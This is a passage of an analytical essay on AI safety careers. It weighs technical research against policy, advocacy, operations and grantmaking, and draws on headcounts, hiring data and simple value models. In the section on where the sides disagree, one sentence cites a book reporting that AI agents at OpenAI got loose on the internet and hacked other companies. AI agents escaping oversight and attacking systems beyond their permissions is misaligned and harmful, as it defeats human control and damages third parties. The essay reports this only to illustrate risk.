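Non-technical work also includes many tasks that an organisation can give someone for a few hours or days. *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (2026) is by a generalist who had just received a first offer of paid work in the field and suspected that a full-time offer would not have come so soon. An organisation risks little by paying someone for a couple of days, and both sides find out whether they work well together.

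An experienced grantmaker replied that freelance tasks need a clear end and a clear standard of quality. Examples are building a website, writing a research memo, documenting a process, or helping to review proposals at a busy time. Somebody inside the organisation must first spend a lot of time defining the task. The grantmaker added that small tasks often uncover bigger problems, such as unclear priorities or tension between colleagues. A full-time generalist can notice and deal with these, while a freelancer is usually afraid of overstepping.

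Poor-quality work is another risk. Safety organisations choose staff very carefully, but they can't justify vetting someone that thoroughly for a short project. Suppose a task would take an employee 16 hours, while defining it for a freelancer takes eight and checking the result takes four. The organisation saves four hours if the work is usable. If the employee has to redo one task in four, the average saving is zero.

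Part-time help is more worthwhile when the same person comes back, since each new task needs less explanation. A finance director in Australia who works part-time for several organisations said they prefer regular monthly work to single projects for this reason. They found they could learn what they needed to know on the job. An organisation with ten staff may need a finance director for only half a day a week.

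Running all of operations is harder to divide, because the head of operations has to deal with unexpected problems. A small organisation could still manage with a part-time head if another employee can make urgent decisions on the other days.

Grant review is easier to divide, since a reviewer can read one application and write an opinion without waiting for anyone. The funder has to state its priorities clearly enough for an outsider to apply them, and it must not ask reviewers to judge their own colleagues. Someone still has to run the fund, which includes comparing the reviewers' opinions and answering to donors.

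Policy advocacy depends on trust and timing. The people MATS Research interviewed said that much of what an advocate needs to know about government can't be learned by reading. They stressed building relationships with people who disagree, accepting partial victories and understanding political timing. If a legislator's office asks on Wednesday for comments by Friday, an advocate who works only on Mondays and Tuesdays may miss the request.

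Policy work includes explaining technical issues in memos and briefings. A part-time specialist can write many of these in advance, while a full-time advocate keeps in touch with officials. A former official could also help by advising for an hour or two a week on how a particular department makes decisions.

Some writing jobs are part-time by design. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team* offered a writer three to four hours' work a day for three to four weeks each quarter. That is roughly 45 to 80 hours a quarter, or about 9% to 15% of a full-time job. The work is concentrated in the weeks when the team writes its scripts.

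### What employers offer

Few organisations advertise part-time jobs. *Jobs*, an online list that covers AI safety and other causes such as animal welfare and global health, included about 180 jobs posted between early February and early March 2026. Only ten were open to part-time work. These included a newsletter editor at the Center for AI Safety and an operations specialist at the think tank Pour Demain, but none involved leading research or running a fund.

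Part of the reason may be the time hiring takes. AISI's *Careers* lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for applicants to technical posts. Running these takes AISI's staff about as long for a half-time post as for a full-time one.

The list probably understates how flexible employers are. All four of AISI's posts on it are listed as full-time, but in another recent advert, for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, AISI wanted a full-time commitment and was "open to part-time arrangements". That scientist would have a lot of freedom over their research and no staff to manage, which makes the job easier to divide. By contrast, GovAI's *Research Fellow* posts are full-time two-year contracts for researchers who also supervise juniors. A good candidate for an independent research post therefore has reason to ask about part-time work even if the advert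 doesn't mention it.

Other employers state a minimum. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a research post on technology and security as full-time but would accept four days a week. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, accepts far fewer hours. Its *Research Analyst* offers work for one or two days a week alongside a doctorate or another job, or only during the summer.

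CAIF expects to hire several analysts on these terms and shapes each role around the person's experience and interests. Research is not its main activity, so it may have more small projects to hand out than a laboratory does.

A secondment, in which someone works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns to their own, avoids the weekly overheads of part-time work. In 2024, AISI advertised a post as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months, with full-time, part-time or flexible hours. The main drawback is the time a newcomer needs to become useful. If that takes three months, it uses up a quarter of a one-year secondment but an eighth of a two-year one.

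University staff can also contribute without changing jobs. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes a programme in which academics work with the institute's technical staff on safety research. A formal post split between a university and a safety organisation would give the academic more time for this research, provided the university reduced their teaching.

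## Technical research or policy, advocacy and operations: the arguments

Someone with 20 or 40 hours a week for AI safety still has to choose between technical research and policy, advocacy or operations. People who favour technical research say that governments can't require safety methods that nobody has invented. People who favour policy and advocacy reply that the methods will come too late, or that companies won't use them, unless governments step in. Others think the field has plenty of people who want to do research but too few who can run the organisations that employ researchers. Almost nobody has measured any of this, so all sides rely on simple models and guesses about how AI will develop.

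### Rules need methods

A law can make developers test a model for dangerous behaviour only if somebody knows how to do the test. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could actually do. Many of the rules assumed techniques that were immature or missing:

- The EU's AI Act tells developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks. For many risks no evaluation existed, and nobody knew how far to trust the ones that did.
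- The Act also makes developers notify regulators of any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators had no way to detect a large training run that a company kept quiet about.
- All three governments wanted companies to protect personal data. Language models could still reveal it in response to carefully chosen prompts, and no reliable method prevented this.

Some of these gaps have probably narrowed since 2024. But a rule doesn't protect people if nobody knows how to meet or enforce it, and Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed rules may also help large companies by keeping smaller ones out.

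The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, goes further, arguing that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of failures is absent. If so, even a law that required every known test would not make a superhuman system safe. RESI wants to define safety precisely and design systems with guarantees, as cryptographers did for secure communication. But it is much less clear how to define safe behaviour for an AI system that can do almost anything.

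Supporters of technical research also expect companies to adopt a good method without being forced. In the discussion of *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), the forum user Linch expected all the major AI companies to make their models safe if doing so took no more than installing a free software package. Researchers would then not need to win a political fight against a very rich industry.

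This depends on the method being cheap. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who wrote the post, imagined that OpenAI or DeepMind built human-level AI within a few years. They gave the company only about a 20% chance of using each of several safety measures that others had proposed. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation.

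Companies will probably adopt a safety method on their own if it makes a product more reliable, but probably not if it delays a launch or makes a model less useful. Even if a careful company does adopt a method of the second kind, that doesn't make a careless competitor's models any safer.

### Buying time for researchers

Larsen and colleagues had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on alignment, but by late 2022 they had changed their minds. They thought about 20% of alignment researchers were working on ways to slow AI development and make companies more careful, and recommended raising this to 40–60%.

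Their main reason was that a delay helps every researcher at once. Suppose the field has N equally productive researchers, and one of them spends a year trying to delay powerful AI. The field loses one researcher-year. If the attempt delays powerful AI by m years, the field gains m × N researcher-years, so the researcher breaks even when:

m = 1 / N

A year of work has to gain only 29 hours if there are 300 researchers, the figure Linch used, or about 15 hours if there are 600, roughly the number of people now in technical work.

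Larsen and colleagues also argued that time just before powerful AI arrives is worth more than time now. By then the field will have more people, they will know what kind of system they are dealing with, and AI assistants might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. Early delays are worth much less. One sceptic pointed out that stopping chip production for a year in 2003 would have led to almost no extra progress on alignment. If Soares is right that research leaders can't go much faster with more colleagues, delay also helps by giving them more years to work.

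Linch objected that about 30,000 people were trying to make AI more capable, 100 times as many as were studying alignment. On a naive calculation, someone would have to be 100 times as good at slowing AI as at safety research to justify switching.

The same model can show where the factor of 100 comes from. Let C be the number of people advancing AI, and suppose that one person working on delay cancels out the work of k of them. A year of this slows AI by k/C of a year, and all N researchers benefit:

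value of delay work / value of research = k × N / C

If k is 1, the delay is less than 18 minutes and delay work is worth a hundredth as much as research. Someone working on delay would have to cancel out the work of 100 people to match a researcher.

Persuading engineers to quit one at a time is unlikely to achieve that, but a law applies to every developer at once, and so could a test that persuades several companies to hold back a model. Another forum user, Emrik, raised a different objection, that the number of people advancing AI cancels out of the comparison because it lowers the chance of success for both research and delay work. Linch replied that slowing AI goes against developers' interests in a way that safety research does not, so persuasion gets harder as more people have a stake. Emrik called these fair points but added that having more AI developers also gives a good argument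 more people to reach.

Both have a point, but Linch's count of opponents looks too high today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted in autumn 2026 that AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. Many of them presumably belong to the group Linch counted as opponents, although it is easier to support a slowdown for everyone than to slow down alone.

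The best choice also depends on how good a researcher someone is. Larsen and colleagues thought the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, while people differed less in how well they could buy time. Suppose 10 of the 300 researchers each produce 50 times as much as each of the others. Because a delay gives those ten more time, an ordinary researcher who switches to buying time breaks even by cancelling out the work of only 38 AI developers. One of the top ten would have to cancel out the work of 1,900 to break even.

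#### When buying time goes wrong

A failed research project usually wastes little more than the researcher's time, but clumsy outreach can make AI developers less willing to listen to anyone in the field. Suppose a year of delay work has a 60% chance of gaining two days and a 40% chance of losing two. It would then gain about 10 hours on average, less than the 15 needed to match research.

Jan Kulveit, another critic of the post, thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for such ambitious work. He saw much of that work as existing AI governance work under a new name. Safety research can also backfire. Some commenters named OpenAI as an organisation that began with safety in mind and ended up making AI more capable.

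Larsen himself worried most that slowing the more careful companies would let a less careful one build powerful AI first. In 2022 the three writers guessed that the leaders were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, which would leave a little room to slow down.

The post is also less opposed to technical work than its title suggests, since its examples of buying time include tests for dangerous behaviour and papers that demonstrate a theoretical risk in a real system. One reader estimated that nearly half the alignment community was already buying time in this sense, and worried that this was too many.

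### More researchers than advocates

A series of forum posts from 2025 argues more narrowly that policy work itself is out of balance. The writer searched the websites of American organisations and counted about 200 full-time-equivalent governance researchers, who study which policies would work, but only about 56 advocates, who try to persuade policymakers. The writer thinks that the main problem is AI companies' incentives, and that a paper changes nothing until somebody takes it to a policymaker with a vote.

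The argument is that research supports advocacy by making advocates more effective, so an extra researcher adds more when there are more advocates to support. Suppose each extra researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 56 advocates, a researcher would add the equivalent of 0.56 advocates, so it would be better to hire another advocate. With 200 advocates, a researcher would add the equivalent of two.

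Many researchers also do some advocacy, but the writer expects them to be less effective per hour than full-time advocates. Full-time advocates repeat the same pitch until it works, learn the habits of Congress, and can justify paying for an office nearby or an expensive directory of staff. If a researcher spends 10% of their time on advocacy and is half as effective per hour, they add 5% as much value as a full-time advocate. That corresponds to a b of 1.3, the pessimistic value in the formula for part-time work. On these assumptions, 200 such researchers add about as much as ten full-time advocates.

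The writer has a stake in the conclusion, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the writer's own advocacy group. The 1% figure is also a guess. Advocates who ask for the wrong law can do harm, and research that prevents one such mistake may be worth more than years of meetings. Still, the case for another governance researcher is weak if nobody can name an official who would act differently after reading the work.

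Policy may also suit people who can't get access to the strongest models. Staff at AI companies can inspect a model's internal workings and study it before release, which most outsiders can't do. Reuel and colleagues note that outsiders without such access have limited ways to find out what data a model was trained on. An outsider might achieve more by helping to pass a law that opens models to independent testing. But outsiders can still do a lot of research on models that anyone can download, and some could take a job at an AI company.

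### Operations and management

An organisation might have money for four more researchers but nobody with time to recruit them, arrange their visas and run a larger office. A good head of operations could make all four hires possible. As in the argument for buying time, the value of the work grows with the number of people it helps.

How much the field gains depends on what the four hires would have done otherwise. If they would all have done safety research elsewhere and been 80% as productive, the head of operations adds the equivalent of 0.8 researchers. If two of them would have left the field, the gain is 2.4 researchers. It also depends on the next-best candidate for the operations job. If that person would have made three of the four hires possible, choosing the better candidate adds one hire.

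Operations staff also can't remove every obstacle. For example, a head of operations can do little about a shortage of senior researchers to supervise new hires.

As one example of how much support an organisation needs, MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $5.4 million on staff in 2026, including $1.3 million (24%) for operations. An organisation with no operations staff would probably gain a lot from its first operations hire, but one that already spends a quarter of its staff budget on operations has less reason to expect the next hire to make room for four researchers.

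### How MIRI changed direction

MIRI has moved from technical work to policy and communication more completely than almost any other organisation in the field. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Around 2003 it turned to making such AI safe, because co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. It concentrated on mathematical research from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed".

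MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around that time and moved into communication and governance in 2023. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

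MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

One person at MIRI added a dissenting note to the update. They thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. They also expected more from influencing AI companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, their doubt about regulation looks reasonable for the American federal government, which has passed little AI legislation.

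By late 2025 MIRI had a team working on technical questions in governance and about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. For 2026 it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, which included most of its governance work.

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a goal of $6 million. That left it with enough in reserve for about 20 months of planned spending, instead of the two years it aims for.

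The new work has reached more people. A book by Yudkowsky and Soares became a bestseller in September 2025, and MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had a valuable influence on their thinking, though MIRI also said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. One critic of the strategy update had predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research, but nobody seems to have measured either outcome.

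MIRI gave up a research programme that it already considered a failure, so by its own estimate it lost little by switching. A researcher whose work is going well would lose much more. The move does show that some technical people can become effective public advocates, but Yudkowsky and Soares had been writing for a wide audience for years.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

Policy work in the United States looks more promising than it did when MIRI changed direction. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, after legislation had largely stalled. Transformer judged after the vote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, even though AI seemed to have decided few races.

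At the end of November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out what such a law might contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026). Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

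President Trump is the main obstacle to Congress regulating AI. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. One adviser to Trump called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control.

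The buying-time model gives a rough idea of what a waiting period would be worth. Suppose 100 advocates work for five years to win a single 60-day wait. If the wait delays powerful AI by 60 days, 600 researchers gain about 99 researcher-years, compared with the 500 person-years the advocates spent. The advocates break even if the law imposes five such waits, or if research during the wait is five times as valuable as research today. With only an even chance of success, they need ten waits, or research ten times as valuable.

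This leaves out the rest of the proposal. Outside testing, or a government's power to stop a dangerous training run, could matter far more than two months of extra research.

The elections are also a better reason for existing advocates to work harder than for researchers to become advocates. Someone who already knows the relevant committee staff can use the opportunity in January, while a researcher who switches now may spend much of the new Congress getting to know them.

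### Technical work for governments

A law like the one Amodei proposes would need people to design its tests, carry them out and judge the results. Reuel and colleagues say governments need technical experts to decide which risks matter most, turn general aims into precise requirements, and check whether companies comply. For example, if a law applies to "high-risk" systems, someone has to decide which systems those are.

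MIRI's governance team does similar work from outside government. It has studied how countries could monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs, and has drafted an international agreement to stop the race to build superintelligence. One technical problem is making chips that report or limit how many calculations they perform and that nobody can secretly alter. Such chips would help close one of the gaps Reuel and colleagues found, because regulators could use them to detect large training runs.

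This kind of work is a good choice for someone with technical skills who can't decide which side is right. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, governments will need to check that companies use the methods, and if it turns out to be very hard, they will need a way to enforce a halt. Kulveit thought the most valuable people were those who understood both the technical problem and the strategic one. The main risk is that no government ever uses the work. Companies might adopt a good safety test voluntarily, but they have little reason to install chips that let others monitor them.

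### Where the sides disagree

Some researchers have become much more optimistic about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

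Others think the hardest part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Events later in 2026 also gave the optimists reason to reconsider. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI that got loose on the internet and hacked other companies that summer.

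You might expect optimists to favour research and pessimists to favour policy, but a simple model gives a different answer. Let p be the chance that researchers find a working method in time, q the chance that companies use it, and r the chance that governments stop dangerous development altogether. Then:

chance of a good outcome = r + (1 − r) × p × q

Suppose q is 50% and r is 5%. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of a good outcome rises when p, q or r rises by ten points.

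| View of alignment | Finding a method (p) | Getting companies to use it (q) | Stopping development (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard (p = 5%) | 4.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| Fairly easy (p = 90%) | 4.8 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

People who are pessimistic about alignment have most to gain from a halt to AI development, which MIRI now works for, while optimists have most to gain from making companies use alignment methods. Russell's view is close to the optimists', since he thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has written that the risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and large investments in safety.

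Ten points are harder to gain in some areas than in others, though. The case for technical research is strongest for people who doubt that politicians will act and who think the problem is hard enough to need more work but easy enough for that work to succeed. MIRI's leaders doubt that research can succeed in time, while Garriga-Alonso doubts that the problem needs much more of it.

In the buying-time model, a year of advocacy has to gain the same 15 hours whether powerful AI is 3 years away or 30. But a bill can take years to pass and come into force, so someone who expects powerful AI within two years may think new laws will come too late. The same person should also doubt that long research projects will finish in time. Larsen and colleagues assumed in 2022 that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. If the early end of that range is right, the late period they most wanted to extend has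 already begun, and a delay now is worth more than it was then.

Research and policy often depend on each other. In the model, a better chance of finding a method makes it more valuable to get companies to use it. A temporary slowdown also needs researchers who will use the extra time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the idea that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if restraint gives alignment research more time. One forum user compared this to work on dangerous viruses, where some people have to design secure laboratories and others have to make sure scientists use them. But the more likely a permanent halt is, the less research on safe superintelligence adds.

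The two kinds of work still compete for people and money, but less than the debate suggests, because few people are equally good at both. Good advocates usually enjoy meeting strangers and quickly sense what they want. Someone who prefers to work alone on difficult problems would probably gain little by leaving research for advocacy, even if the field needs more advocates.

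## What counts of people and vacancies say about the balance

A newcomer usually adds most where people are scarce. Several people have counted the field's staff, trainees or vacancies, and those who looked at hiring mostly conclude that generalists and grantmakers are harder to find than junior researchers. The counts are rough, and even perfect counts couldn't show how many people should do technical work, because that also depends on how much each kind of work contributes.

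### How many people work in AI safety

The figures of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed every relevant organisation found in online searches, then guessed each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The revised version has 604 FTEs at 67 technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones.

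McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff for 2022, so the technical share of the field seems to have fallen from 75% to 55% in three years. But some of the apparent growth in non-technical staff probably comes from the new count's longer list of organisations. In the table published with that count, organisations that already existed in 2022 have about 290 non-technical FTEs. Many of them have grown since, but they seem unlikely to have had only 100 between them in 2022.

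The yearly growth rates are even less reliable. McAleese estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year, but counts each organisation at its present size in every year since it began. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. When a reader objected that the total for 2015 was too high, McAleese agreed.

Other readers questioned who was counted. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, though McAleese had counted 25 FTEs there. Others said that Chinese research groups were missing and thought the numbers for AI companies were too low. One reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years' estimates upward, and suggested that the true number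 today could be 50% to 100% higher.

The count also leaves out most part-time work. McAleese acknowledges that it misses researchers who divide their time between safety and other AI work. If 3,000 academics each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 300 FTEs, half the technical list's total. Nobody knows the real number, but academic interest has grown. An automated search of papers accepted at machine learning conferences found 9 on safety in 2019 and 370 in 2024.

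Estimates for AI companies differ even more. In the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, including about 200 at OpenAI, according to a summary. McAleese estimated 25 at OpenAI, 15 of them technical. Olson presumably used a broader definition of safety work. If all 200 were technical, replacing McAleese's OpenAI figure with Olson's would raise the field's technical share from 55% to 62%.

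There doesn't seem to be a full count for 2026. One forum user extended McAleese's growth curve and got about 1,400 FTEs by May, but a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expected that to be too low.

### Who counts as technical

McAleese's non-technical list mainly covers organisations that do policy research, governance, forecasting or advocacy. It has no category for operations or field-building. MATS, the shared office Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety are on the technical list, with 48 FTEs between them, though they mostly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. An accountant at a technical organisation probably counts as technical too.

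The broader definition of non-technical work includes operations and management. If those 48 people and a fifth of the staff at the remaining technical organisations are counted as non-technical, the field has about 445 technical and 660 non-technical FTEs, and the technical share falls to 40%. The one-fifth is a guess, but it isn't extreme, since MIRI planned to spend 24% of its staff budget on operations.

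The 2025 count of American governance staff lists 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates. The writer classified people by job title and counted anyone who seemed to work only partly on AI governance as half. A manager who supervised both research and advocacy counted as half a researcher and half an advocate. The writer divided support staff between the two groups in proportion to their organisation's research and advocacy work.

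These half-time entries are quick judgements from online biographies, so the decimals suggest more precision than the count has. The ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate also depends on who is left out:

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Add the writer's own ten staff as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI as researchers | 4.0 |
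| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 4.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every version. McAleese's worldwide table is consistent with this, as only 79 of its 489 non-technical FTEs are at organisations classed as advocacy.

### Who is entering the field

Training programmes are weighted much more heavily towards research than existing staff are. Kairos and Constellation estimated in April 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They counted about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with around 300 places. They thought organisations hired only 5 to 10 generalists a year from the programmes that train field-builders.

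The ratio of seven or eight to one overstates the gap between technical and non-technical training, because "research" appears to include policy research. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek identified 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that they produce a few hundred fellows a year. If 500 of the research fellows are in policy, there are 1,500 to 2,000 technical places and about 800 non-technical ones, a ratio of roughly two to one.

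The total is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's count. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 stayed in the field. If the same share of 2,000 fellows stayed, they would add 1,600 people a year, more than twice the technical staff on McAleese's list. The likely reasons for the mismatch are that some people do several fellowships, many don't find a permanent job, and the list is incomplete.

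Fellows also do a lot of research while they train. If 2,000 to 2,500 people a year each work full-time for three months, their work adds up to 500 to 625 FTEs. That is about the size of the whole technical field in McAleese's count, although most fellows are beginners and some programmes are part-time.

Non-research training has started to grow. Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists, in the summer of 2026. Larkin (2026) reports in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that it has already led to two more programmes, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and one that helps technical people move into policy in Washington.

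If the residency places 15 generalists in a year, it will more than double the number its organisers thought organisations were hiring from existing programmes. A student who plans a career around the generalist shortage of 2026 may therefore find a different job market on graduating.

### What employers say they need

80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring. According to its *Survey results*, they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff (who support an organisation's leader and take on whatever most needs doing), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

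None of these is a research profile, which fits the view that non-technical people are scarcer. But 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many leaders gave each answer or what kinds of organisation they ran. Some of the shortages may also be easy to fix. Respondents thought that one to three years of policy experience was enough for many policy jobs, and that a course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI for most jobs outside technical research.

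Evidence from a smaller set of interviews, with staff at eight organisations, is more mixed. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half of the AI safety jobs they filled were close to operations. But the head of a small research organisation had solved its operations problem by hiring through a referral. Several people said the field had plenty of motivated junior generalists but too few senior ones, much as MATS interviewees said of researchers.

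Job adverts are the largest source of data. One analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security posts that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each post with one or more important skills, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Skill | All posts (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership posts (349) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
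| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | not reported | 52% |

Research is the most common skill overall, but about a quarter of the research posts also carry the policy label. The operations share is probably too high, because the board also used that label for strategy until mid-2024. The clearest finding is that leadership posts rarely list research skills, although many leaders may still need to understand the research.

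Adverts show how often organisations recruit, which isn't the same as how short they are of people. Suppose the field has 100 operations staff and 100 researchers, and that 30 operations staff and 10 researchers leave each year. Employers will advertise three times as many operations jobs as research jobs, even if they fill every post within a week. Counts of adverts also miss jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts. One advert may cover several hires, or an organisation may advertise the same job twice.

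### The shortage of grantmakers

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30–60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raises the estimate to 70–90.

Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each directs roughly $17 million to $33 million on average. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026), who manages grantmaking at Coefficient, says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably direct over $30 million in their first year, and possibly over $100 million.

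A grantmaker's contribution is smaller than the sum they direct, because some of the projects would get money anyway. Suppose a grantmaker directs $30 million, and without them, other funders would have paid for half of it and the other $15 million would have been granted a year later. If a year's delay makes a grant 20% less useful, the grantmaker adds the same value as $3 million of extra grants. If the delay makes the money useless, because powerful AI arrives first or the founders take other jobs, they add $15 million. Either amount is far more than a salary, provided the money goes to good projects.

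Several readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was real. The forum user who estimated 1,400 FTEs divided that by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each. This seemed manageable to the user, especially as many of the 28 work for companies or governments and need no grants. Another Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison is with people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Finding a founder for a project that doesn't exist yet takes much longer than renewing a grant.

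The writer Scott Alexander had a more practical objection. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes helped, brings in temporary grantmakers who allocate millions of dollars within a month or two. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient can't do the same.

Muehlhauser answered that an organisation may want money from other funders, may be waiting for a review, or may have uses for the money that are good but not good enough. Much of the new staff's time would also go into strategy and creating new projects. These answers are reasonable, but they mean the shortage depends on Coefficient's standards as well as the supply of people. Another reader asked why funders don't investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell replied that funders had already become less strict over the previous year.

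Part-time staff could do some of this work. A forum user familiar with the problem wrote that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, while many would be happy to advise or to work about ten hours a week. But a funder would have to recruit and train four such people to get the hours of one full-time grantmaker. If each takes 80 hours to recruit and train, the total is 320 hours, which is only about 8% of the hours the four would work over two years.

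### Why a vacancy can stay open

A vacancy that is hard to fill doesn't prove that filling it would do a lot of good. Kairos and Constellation report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the main requirements. There are at least four possible reasons for this.

Some non-technical posts may go unfilled because the pay is too low. Żurek notes that technical posts typically pay better, and that leading an organisation often brings no more reward than doing research, despite the extra risk. Suppose a non-profit offers $90,000 for a head of operations and finds nobody, but could hire someone good for $140,000. If the hire is worth $500,000 a year to its work, as it claims, it should pay the extra $50,000. If it doesn't, the job may be worth less than it says, though funders'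 rules or fairness to other staff could also prevent it from paying more.

Employers may also ask for more than the job needs. They often want generalists who are competent, committed to preventing AI catastrophes and already familiar with the field. If 20% of applicants meet each requirement independently, only 0.8% meet all three. Some people in the eight-organisation interviews thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks for most generalist jobs. A commenter strongly doubted this, at least without a lot of individual mentoring. If the commenter is wrong, employers could stop requiring familiarity with the field, which in this example would give them five times as many candidates.

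Employers may be searching in the wrong places. Żurek wrote that there are almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, but a reader pointed out that the environmental, labour and civil rights movements have built networks of volunteers and staff for decades. Someone who runs a career course was surprised to hear of a shortage of senior generalists, because many experienced professionals on the course wanted to enter AI safety. The interviewees mostly hired through personal connections, so they may never have met these people.

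Finally, generalists may have no good way to learn the job. A future researcher can take an introductory course, do a part-time project, join a full-time fellowship and then apply for a job. Generalists have had no comparable path, so employers see few candidates who have proved themselves. There is little formal training for grantmaking either.

Training more people is the obvious solution only for the last cause. If pay is the problem, a new fellowship will mostly produce people who later leave for better salaries. If employers reject good outsiders, a capable person who switches to operations may be rejected too.

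The number of qualified applicants affects how much one more person adds. Suppose the best candidate for a research job would produce 10 units of value and the second-best 9. By taking the job, the best candidate adds 1 unit, plus whatever the second-best achieves elsewhere. A generalist who would produce 6 units in a job that would otherwise stay empty adds all 6. But if the generalist would produce only half a unit, the researcher adds more, however long the generalist job has been vacant.

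Many of the people who describe these shortages also have a stake in them. Kairos and Constellation published their estimates when they announced the Generator Residency. Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. They may still be right, since people who have trouble hiring are the most likely to start a training programme. But their estimates would be more convincing if someone with nothing to gain had checked them.

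### A model of the best split

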